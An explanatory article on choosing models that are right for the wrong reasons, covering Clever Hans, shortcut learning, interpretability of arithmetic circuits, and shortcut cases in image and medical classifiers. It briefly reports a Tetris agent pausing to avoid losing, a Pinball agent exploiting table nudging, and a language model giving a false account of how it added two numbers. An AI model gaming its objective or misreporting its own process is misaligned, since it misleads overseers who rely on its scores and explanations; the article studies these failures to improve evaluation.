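# Rejecting Right Answers Reached by the Wrong Internal Route During Model Selection

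## What does it mean for a model to be right by the wrong route?

Model selection in machine learning means choosing one of several candidates: trained models, checkpoints saved partway through training, prompts, or policies for an agent. People usually choose the candidate with the most correct outputs on test examples. But a candidate can produce correct outputs by relying on something incidental to the task, and then fail when that is missing. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in Berlin that seemed able to do arithmetic.

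### The horse

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching his horse Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. By 1904 he was giving free daily demonstrations in a courtyard. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten. He also gave calendar dates, spelled words in a number code and identified musical notes, and he did some of this for strangers while von Osten was away. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, reported that they had looked for signals to the horse and found none.

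Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled experiments through October and November. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, describes two things that he varied.

Pfungst tested whether Hans's accuracy depended on the questioner knowing the answer. He showed the horse number cards that nobody else present could see, and Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that fatigue or mood couldn't explain the failures. In one run the card showed 8 and Hans tapped 14; the questioner then looked at the card, asked again, and got 8. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when they repeated the same sums with the totals known.

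The other was whether Hans could see the questioner. In these trials, the questioner knew the answer but stood behind the edge of a large blinder. Hans was right in 2 of 35 trials (6%) when he could not see the questioner and in 89% of 56 trials when he could. The results of an earlier round with poorer screens were much less clear. Hans was right in 24% of trials when he could not see the questioner, 82% when he could, and 72% of the 39 trials where Pfungst could not tell. Anyone who counted those doubtful trials as "unseen" would have got about 53% for the unseen trials and might have decided that sight hardly mattered. According to Pfungst, several observers made roughly this mistake.

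Hans was responding to the questioner's head movements. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Von Osten's jerk could be as small as a fifth of a millimetre. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until 14, Hans tapped 14. The tests with blinders had already shown that Hans needed to see something, and these deliberately produced wrong answers showed that it was the questioner's movements.

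The horse's correct answers misled many careful people because two explanations predicted them equally well. In the ordinary courtyard show, a horse that calculates and a horse that watches the questioner both give the right answer about nine times in ten, so even a thousand correct answers favour neither explanation. When the questioner doesn't know the answer, a calculating horse should still be right about nine times in ten, but a watching horse should be right only by luck.

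People were most impressed that Hans answered strangers. This was evidence against a secret code between horse and owner, but it didn't remove the cue, because a stranger who knew the answer bent forward and jerked his head just as von Osten did. The September group had set out to answer a narrower question, whether anyone was using tricks, and its members watched for the kinds of signals circus trainers use. Stumpf later admitted that he could not believe a horse would see movements that a circus manager missed.

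Von Osten also had an excuse for every failure. He said that Hans had lost respect for questioners who didn't know the answer, and that he was being stubborn when he made mistakes at dusk. Von Osten never skipped ahead in his lessons, either. Pfungst thought that if he had asked early on for the logarithm of 1000, he would have been amazed to find that no question was too hard for Hans.

### Shortcuts, and the data that hides them

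The same situation arises with trained models. A developer trains a model on one set of examples and holds back others, called validation data, to compare candidate models. Validation accuracy is the share of these held-back examples that a candidate gets right. Validation data are normally in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source and conditions as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from different conditions. For Hans, questions were in-distribution when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and out-of-distribution when the questioner was hidden or didn't know it.

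A model's mechanism, or route, is the internal computation that takes it from input to output. A shortcut is a rule that gives correct answers on the available data but fails in other conditions the task is meant to cover.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the general account of shortcuts, bringing together failures that researchers in vision, language, game-playing and fairness had mostly discussed under separate names. The paper classifies the rules a network could implement by where they work. Some rules fit the training data but fail on new data from the same distribution, which is the overfitting that validation exists to catch. Among the rules that pass validation, some keep working when conditions change. Those that fail are shortcuts, and in-distribution validation does not catch them.

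In a toy experiment, they trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched the categories, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well: the object's shape, which was the intended rule, its location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller).

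On this account, a shortcut requires both a convenient regularity in the data, such as grass under most cows, and a training method that accepts any feature that separates the categories, as standard training does. Collecting more data doesn't reliably help, since a larger dataset from the same kind of source usually contains the same regularity. But Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their failure on out-of-distribution data, so their definition can identify a shortcut only after someone has found a test that exposes it, which is later than people choosing between candidate models would like.

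### Cows and camels

A thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a good example of a model being right by the wrong route. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can label the animals fairly well from the landscape.

In a hypothetical example, two models classify photographs of cows and camels. Model A uses the animal's shape and is right on 93% of the validation photographs. Model B uses the background, answering "cow" for green and "camel" for sand. The background matches the animal in 95% of the validation photographs, so B is right on 95% of them, and a developer who selects on validation accuracy picks B. If later photographs come from somewhere the background matches only half the time, B's accuracy falls to 50%.

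| Per 1,000 photographs | Background matches | Background does not match | A is right on | B is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 950 | 50 | 930 | 950 |
| New location | 500 | 500 | 930 | 500 |

B's lead of two points has become a deficit of 43, and with two animals to choose from, 50% is what a coin would score. (The example assumes that shape is just as easy to see in the new place. In practice A would probably slip a little too.)

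B was wrong on all 50 mismatched photographs in the validation set, but its small advantage on the other 950 outweighed those errors. A larger validation set from the same source would not have helped. With 100,000 photographs, the background would still match in about 95% of them, and the developer would be more confident in the wrong choice.

Arjovsky and colleagues put part of the blame on the common practice of pooling data, shuffling it, and splitting it at random into training and test sets. Shuffling gives both sets the same mix of backgrounds. If developers kept the photographs separate by country, and cows stood on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of the other's, the difference would be a sign that the link between cows and grass is unreliable. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did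 in the past.

It might seem that a shortcut could only ever beat a sound rule by a hair, as B does here. A small numerical model from the same paper suggests otherwise. A quantity $Y$ has a cause $X_1$ and leaves a trace $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1,$$

where $X_1$ itself also has variance $\sigma^2$. Take $\sigma^2 = 10$. The best prediction of $Y$ from the cause alone has a mean squared error of 10. The best prediction from the trace alone has an error of $20/21$, or about 0.95, so on in-distribution data the trace wins by a factor of ten. Now suppose that something interferes with the trace and sets $X_2$ to a million whatever $Y$ is. The prediction from the cause is exactly as good as before, and the prediction from the trace is off by nearly a million.

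Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, found a similar problem with real photographs. A commercial image recogniser labelled a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence but missed a cow on a beach. They then trained classifiers on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. The error rate was 19.06% at the sites used in training and 41.04% at new sites in the same region, with the same species. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. So background is probably not the only cause, and a drop in accuracy is not enough to identify the route that caused it.

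Beery and colleagues also tracked accuracy on two validation sets in each experiment, one from familiar sites and one from a site outside the training data. Unusually, they saved two models, the one they expected to do best at familiar sites and the one they expected to do best at new ones. Researchers still use the dataset for this kind of test; *WildIng* (2026) pairs it with pictures from the African savanna to check whether a wildlife model carries over from one continent to another.

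### Models, prompts and policies

In the cow example, the candidates are trained models that differ in their learned weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A model's mechanism is what its weights compute.

When the candidates are prompts, the model stays fixed and only the text changes. Suppose a firm compares twenty prompts for sorting customer emails into complaints and enquiries. In one prompt's worked examples, every complaint is long and every enquiry is short. If the validation emails follow the same pattern, that prompt may win because it leads the model to sort by length. Someone reading the prompt might suspect this but couldn't confirm it from the wording alone, because the mechanism is the computation the model performs when given the prompt.

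A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and developers usually select policies by reward or success rate. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it never lost. Pausing satisfies the score its designer wrote down but not the purpose behind that score. The cow photographs are different because each has a right answer that exists apart from the scoring.

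### Correct output, reliable process

An output can be correct even if the process behind it is unreliable. An answer key settles whether a single output is correct. When B labels a cow on grass "cow", the label is correct, whatever anyone discovers about B's internals. Reliability concerns inputs that nobody has tried yet, and any claim about it must specify a range of conditions, such as which photographs and where they were taken. A is wrong 7% of the time but is still more reliable than B across landscapes.

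A model that has learned a task and a model that relies on a shortcut can have identical accuracy, as Van der Linden points out in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, yet people tend to read high accuracy as evidence that a model has learned the task. In The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, Heinzerling (2019) proposed that until researchers have checked a new language dataset for simple cues, they should claim only that a model performs well on that dataset, not that it can do the task the dataset stands for. Geirhos and colleagues go a bit further and adapt Morgan's Canon, an old rule in animal psychology against crediting an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one would explain what it did. In their version, researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results. They say plainly that deep networks can acquire high-level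 abilities, but a good score on a dataset isn't enough to establish that one has.

Hans's method nearly always produced the right answer when the questioner knew it and stood within about three and a half metres. But someone who needs a sum done usually doesn't know the total, and Hans was useless to that person. Similarly, validation photographs are labelled with the right answers, but the photographs a model is given in use are not, so the people relying on B have no labels to show them when the background has misled it.

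## When is a mechanism faulty and not merely unfamiliar?

A candidate's mechanism is faulty if it gives wrong answers somewhere the task is meant to cover (reliability), uses information it isn't allowed to use (legitimacy), or produces a false explanation when the task asks for a correct one (explanation). A candidate can fail on any one of these grounds and pass on the others. Clever Hans and the background-reading cow classifier are easy to recognize as faulty because both failed once conditions changed. Many mechanisms inside trained networks look just as odd but work perfectly well, so the fact that no person would do a task that way is not enough reason to call a mechanism faulty.

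### Reliability, legitimacy and explanation

Because reliability is relative to a range of conditions, the same candidate can be sound for one user and faulty for another. Suppose a safari company only wants to sort its own archive, shot in the same places as the validation photographs. The background classifier will still be slightly more accurate than the shape classifier there, so the company should use it. In an app that strangers will use anywhere, the same classifier is faulty. Users can test a candidate by collecting inputs from the stated range, especially ones where relying on the suspected cue would give the wrong answer, and counting the errors. Whether to reject the candidate depends on how many errors it makes, how serious they are, and whether another candidate makes fewer.

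A mechanism can be illegitimate even when it makes no errors. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hiring algorithm whose decisions on résumés favoured men. A similar algorithm could predict a firm's own hiring decisions perfectly, this year and every year after, partly by using the applicant's sex. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some regulations ban the use of protected characteristics in certain decisions. Under such a rule, perfect accuracy would not justify using the algorithm. A developer can test for this problem by changing only the applicant's stated sex and checking whether the output changes. That test misses proxies, such as membership of a women's chess club, so the developer may also have to examine the model's internal workings. One confirmed use of a banned characteristic is enough to reject the model.

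Leaked labels also belong here. A leaked label is an answer that has slipped into the input, such as a hospital record listing a drug that doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis the model is supposed to make. The developer can delete that field and measure accuracy again. The main reason to reject is that the original score never measured diagnosis. (The candidate will probably also fail in use, when the field is still empty, so this case overlaps with reliability.)

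The explanation ground applies only when someone needs an explanation, and the right test depends on what is being explained. If a student asks why a bridge design is unsafe, an engineer can check the model's answer against the design without examining the model's internals. But when an auditor asks how the model reached its verdict, checking the answer requires evidence about the mechanism. A candidate that gives a false account of its mechanism is unsuitable for the auditor's purposes, though it might still be a fine choice where people need only the verdict.

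Whether a mechanism is faulty does not depend on whether it resembles a human one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as "intended" depends on who is judging, and that in medicine or safety-critical work developers may want a better rule than the one humans use.

### Addition by rotation

The best-understood example of a strange but sound mechanism comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. This works like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 gives 37 because 150 is 37 past a full turn. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training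 data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the finished network computes:

1. It places each number on several circles. On circle $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/113$, which the network stores as the pair $\cos\theta_a$ and $\sin\theta_a$. The network relies on five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

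2. It combines the two inputs by a school identity, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$

with a matching identity for the sine.

3. For every possible answer $c$, it rotates back by the angle of $c$:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c.$$

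4. It adds up the results from the five circles and outputs the $c$ with the highest total.

With 100 + 50 and $c = 37$, the difference $a+b-c$ is 113, which is a whole number of turns on every circle. Each cosine is therefore 1 and the total is 5. The neighbouring answer 38 gets a total of about −2. The answer 45 nearly ties on the first circle, with a cosine of 0.998, but its total over all five is only about 1.4, which is why the network needs more than one circle. (These totals weight the circles equally. The trained network gives some of them more weight than others.)

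To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any of the five made the network's loss, a measure of error, much worse, while deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. People aren't taught to add this way, but the mechanism is not faulty on the reliability ground. That is easy to establish here because anyone can run the network on all 12,769 pairs.

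The more familiar strategy failed. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs, much as a child learns a table by rote, which was useless for pairs it had not been trained on.

A sound mechanism can also look disordered because the investigator is using the wrong tool. Small networks learn modular multiplication too, and earlier analyses found them using nearly every frequency, which suggested a less orderly algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent disorder to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. The transform suited to multiplication shows that the network converts each number to its discrete logarithm and then adds the logarithms. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, 5,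 which matches 12 modulo 7. A reviewer who rejected this network as unreadable would have penalised it for the reviewer's own choice of transform.

Rotation appears in more than one architecture. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network trained to do modular addition with pictures.

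### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their mechanisms are less tidy. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other finds only the exact last digit, using a memorised entry that maps numbers ending in 6 and 9 to a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. Researchers who traced this computation found that the model also uses this entry in text with no visible sum, such as a citation where it had to predict a journal's year from its volume number. When they replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

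Suppose, as a simplification, that the model picks the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. The answer is then exact whenever the estimate is off by less than five. An estimate of 92 gives the correct answer, 95, but an estimate of 89 gives 85. So a tester who knows the route can expect a wrong answer to be off by exactly ten.

The model's explanation of how it got 95 was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is not how it computed the sum. Whether the false explanation is a fault depends on who is asking. It makes no difference to a shopper who wants only the total, and it gives a child who wants to learn addition a good method. But it misleads an auditor who wants to know how the model works, and the same failing is more serious when an AI agent reports how it reached a scientific result.

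Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four open models released between 2021 and 2024, including Llama3-8B, and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the relevant layers were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour. Each of these neurons follows a crude rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, that neuron and many others with unrelated rules each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons that follow one type of rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell from 95% by about 29 points on average, with other rules still producing the remaining correct answers.

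Claude's two paths are heuristics too, so calling Llama3-8B's mechanism a "bag of heuristics" doesn't show that it is faulty. The evidence against it is that the model gets some sums wrong within the range it is supposed to handle. A developer can't find these weak spots by counting the rules that cover each sum. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect sums, the incorrect ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

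Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether "bag of heuristics" is the right description. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models store numbers along a helix and add by rotating it, much as Nanda's network does. One of the three was GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues also examined. The two accounts may well be compatible, since a rule like "the first number is even" amounts to a position on a circle with a period of two. Nikankin and colleagues accept that these circular features exist but think they are only part of the mechanism. *a geometric calculator*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, grants that storing a number on a set of circles probably seems alien, but it is a standard mathematical technique. Each circle only has to give the sum modulo its own period, so for 6 + 8 a circle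 of period ten gives 4.

For someone choosing a model, knowing which sums it gets wrong matters more than settling which description of its mechanism is right, and studying the mechanism can help identify those sums. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a one-layer model that handles each digit position in a separate stream, with different algorithms for different positions. Their analysis identified a rare kind of sum on which the model had high error and explained why it struggled. The fault was the model's error on these sums, not its unusual use of separate streams.

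### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers can check a strange method of addition once they understand it, because sums have known answers. Image classifiers are harder to judge because they sometimes rely on patterns that people cannot perceive.

The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people notice nothing but a classifier gets them wrong. Many researchers took these errors for glitches. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they can arise from real patterns in the data. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

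$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took training pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each one imperceptibly until a standard classifier put it in a chosen wrong class. They relabelled each picture with that wrong class and trained a new classifier on the results. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs called cats, for example. Yet the new classifier correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when the wrong class was fixed for each original class.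 Ordinary training gives 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

The 43.7% result is more impressive because the visible content of the pictures in that version consistently pointed to the wrong label. A classifier that learned from that content would have got nearly every test picture wrong, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information about the true classes. Ilyas and colleagues add that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well.

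This is a good argument against rejecting a mechanism for being inhuman, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is reliable. Usefulness is defined as an average over one distribution of data, and by that definition green pasture was a useful feature for recognising cows. Geirhos and colleagues count high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the human eye among the subtler shortcut features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) made a related concession in their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They denied ever claiming that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and wrote that developers also have to make sure their models learn the right features.

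Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, supported the objection with an experiment. They built one set of pictures containing only the robust features and another containing only the non-robust ones, and trained networks on each in four ways, three of which use no labels. For each method, they calculated the ratio of the result to what the same method achieves on natural pictures, and they used the worst of the four ratios as the score. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. On a larger dataset, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. They conclude that non-robust features act like shortcuts tied to one way of training.

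That may be a bit strong. A developer who deploys an ordinary label-trained classifier needs the features to work for that classifier, and a poor result under another training method isn't an error in use. Li and colleagues also found that the features people can see gave little protection against attack under the other training methods, so looking sensible doesn't guarantee that a feature is robust. Whether the classifier is faulty depends on the scope of its use. Nobody is crafting tiny changes to defeat an app that sorts family albums, so relying on invisible patterns may do no harm there. In a filter that people actively try to get past, those changes are part of the task and the same classifier is faulty.

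*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. During model selection, another candidate may well lack a given blind spot, but candidates trained on the same data are likely to share its non-robust features, in which case switching models won't help.

### The doctor in translation

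In all these cases the mechanism produces a wrong answer on some input, or could. Lee and colleagues give an example where the output is correct whichever route produced it. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, but Spanish grammar requires a choice, and a model translates it as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The model may have used the masculine because it is the grammatical default in Spanish, or because doctors in its training data were mostly men. The second route relies on a stereotype, and a developer might want to reject it as illegitimate even though the translation is correct.

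A natural next step is to look for the part of the model responsible. Lee and colleagues imagine a neuron that causes the model to output "el", in a model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. The neuron fires for every doctor, which looks like proof of the stereotype. But in those data "doctor" and "male" pick out exactly the same people, so the neuron could equally mean "male", and a neuron that registers a man's stated sex is doing legitimate work. No number of further examples from the same data would settle it. A sentence about a man who isn't a doctor would. (To test for the grammatical default, one could try "The nurse lost a stethoscope". A model following the default should still choose the masculine, while one following stereotypes would probably switch to the feminine.)

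From cases like this, Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, can serve as a form of evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. "This neuron fires because the person is a doctor" is falsifiable because it implies that the neuron does not fire for a male plumber. A claim is reproducible if it holds up across repeated runs and on inputs unlike those that suggested it. As a counterexample, Lee and colleagues cite an internal feature linked to refusing requests, which researchers found using chat-formatted text but which did not carry over to ordinary web text. A claim is predictive if it specifies in advance what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. They consider this the deciding requirement in the translation case because both readings of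 the neuron could be reproducible, and only their different predictions about unfamiliar sentences can show which one justifies intervening.

They rate four common families of interpretability methods against these standards and find that none meets all three. The ratings in this position paper are the researchers' own judgement, but the standards seem right for anyone who wants to reject an accurate candidate because of its internal mechanism. Nanda's account of modular addition does well against them. The deletion tests could have contradicted it, and it held broadly for networks with different depths, prime numbers and amounts of training data. But producing it took a great deal of manual work on a one-layer network that does a single task.

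## Which accurate models turned out to rely on shortcuts?

The best-documented cases come from photographs, medical images and language. In most of them, researchers found the shortcut only after the model had scored well on a standard test.

### A tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers on 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises local edge patterns and passes the summary to a simple linear model. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision (how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures) of 80.45% for the Fisher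 vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the output. The network's heatmaps centred on the horse and rider, while those of the older Fisher vector classifier centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a small copyright mark. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled it a horse, much as Pfungst had produced wrong answers by deliberately moving his head.

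The tag can't account for the whole score, because four fifths of the horse pictures didn't have one. Many of the untagged pictures came from show-jumping events, where the classifier relied on the hurdles. The Fisher vector classifier's published score on horses was suspiciously high, at 80% compared with 42% to 60% on every other animal. The network did about as well on birds and cats as on horses. Yet the tag went unnoticed for almost a decade.

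The network had a shortcut too. It accepted only square pictures, so the developers padded each picture to a square by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they checked the heatmaps by hand, and found it only when they used software to cluster them. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. A developer who chose the network for its horse heatmaps would have chosen well but still had a model with a shortcut.

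The same researchers examined networks that play Atari games. A Pinball agent outscored human players without using the flippers. It moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. The strategy is fine if the task is only to score points in this software, but it would fail on a real table, which would tilt after a few strong nudges, or in an updated game that limited nudging.

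Heatmaps can also reveal a sensible strategy. As a Breakout agent trained, its heatmaps shifted from the ball to the paddle and then to the edges of the brick wall, where it had learned to dig tunnels so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks. Good human players do this as well. (The fully trained agents had a different weakness, which was that they failed to press the button that launches a new ball after losing one.)

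### Hospitals, markers and chest drains

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, Indiana University's patient network.

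The network's 0.931 on the combined X-rays was misleading even for the two original hospitals. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so knowing the hospital helped a lot. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients only by hospital would score 0.861.

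About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the other X-rays came from the NIH. If we pair a random pneumonia case with a random other X-ray, about 73% of pairs have the pneumonia case from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, and the rule ranks all of these correctly. In about another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and the rule gets half credit for a tie. Together, these pairs give the rule a score of about 0.86.

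Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH X-rays. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

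Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals encourage networks to use the hospital as a cue. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with the same overall pneumonia rate of about 5%, but divided the cases between the hospitals differently in each set.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
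| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The five networks rank in exactly the opposite order in the two columns. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the differences between neighbouring figures in the last column could easily be due to chance. The general pattern still counts against selecting models on internal results.

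However, the network trained on both hospitals' original data, which probably relied on the hospital cue, also scored highest at Indiana. It scored 0.815, compared with 0.756 for a network trained only on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.725 for one trained only on the NIH's. The margins of error overlap, but a developer who rejected the combined network because of its shortcut might well have chosen a worse one.

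Using data from only one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers. A network could tell the two departments' portable X-rays apart with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

Developers of early COVID-19 detectors often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources could stand in for the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combining 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with negative ones from the NIH. Their networks performed well on held-back X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance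 on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first set, even though all the Spanish X-rays came from one region.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network didn't cause it. Many of the Spanish patients might have tested positive without visible signs of the disease, but the drop remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

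Heatmaps highlighted the left-right markers, the image edges and the patients' shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive X-ray and a negative one. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top of the image, where they tended to be in positive ones, also raised the predicted odds.

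The models kept half their performance at the Spanish hospitals, but some of that may have come from shortcuts. Shoulder position differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets, so that cue still worked. Networks could also identify a patient's sex at new hospitals, which would help wherever infection rates differ between men and women. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19.

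These models may never have influenced a diagnosis. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported evidence that several hospitals installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

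Recent medical models also show signs of shortcuts, although the evidence is harder to interpret. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain already in place. An earlier network had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They trained simple classifiers on its internal layers and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

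The small gap doesn't rule out that MedCLIP relies on drains, because a drain can't help a model tell the sick from the healthy within a group where everyone has one. Pedersen and colleagues also found that the classifiers on the later layers gave more confident predictions for healthy patients with drains than for healthy patients without them, which is consistent with a shortcut. But the drain labels for healthy patients came from another model and weren't reliable. When the researchers inspected five X-rays by eye, three contained a drain despite the label "no drain".

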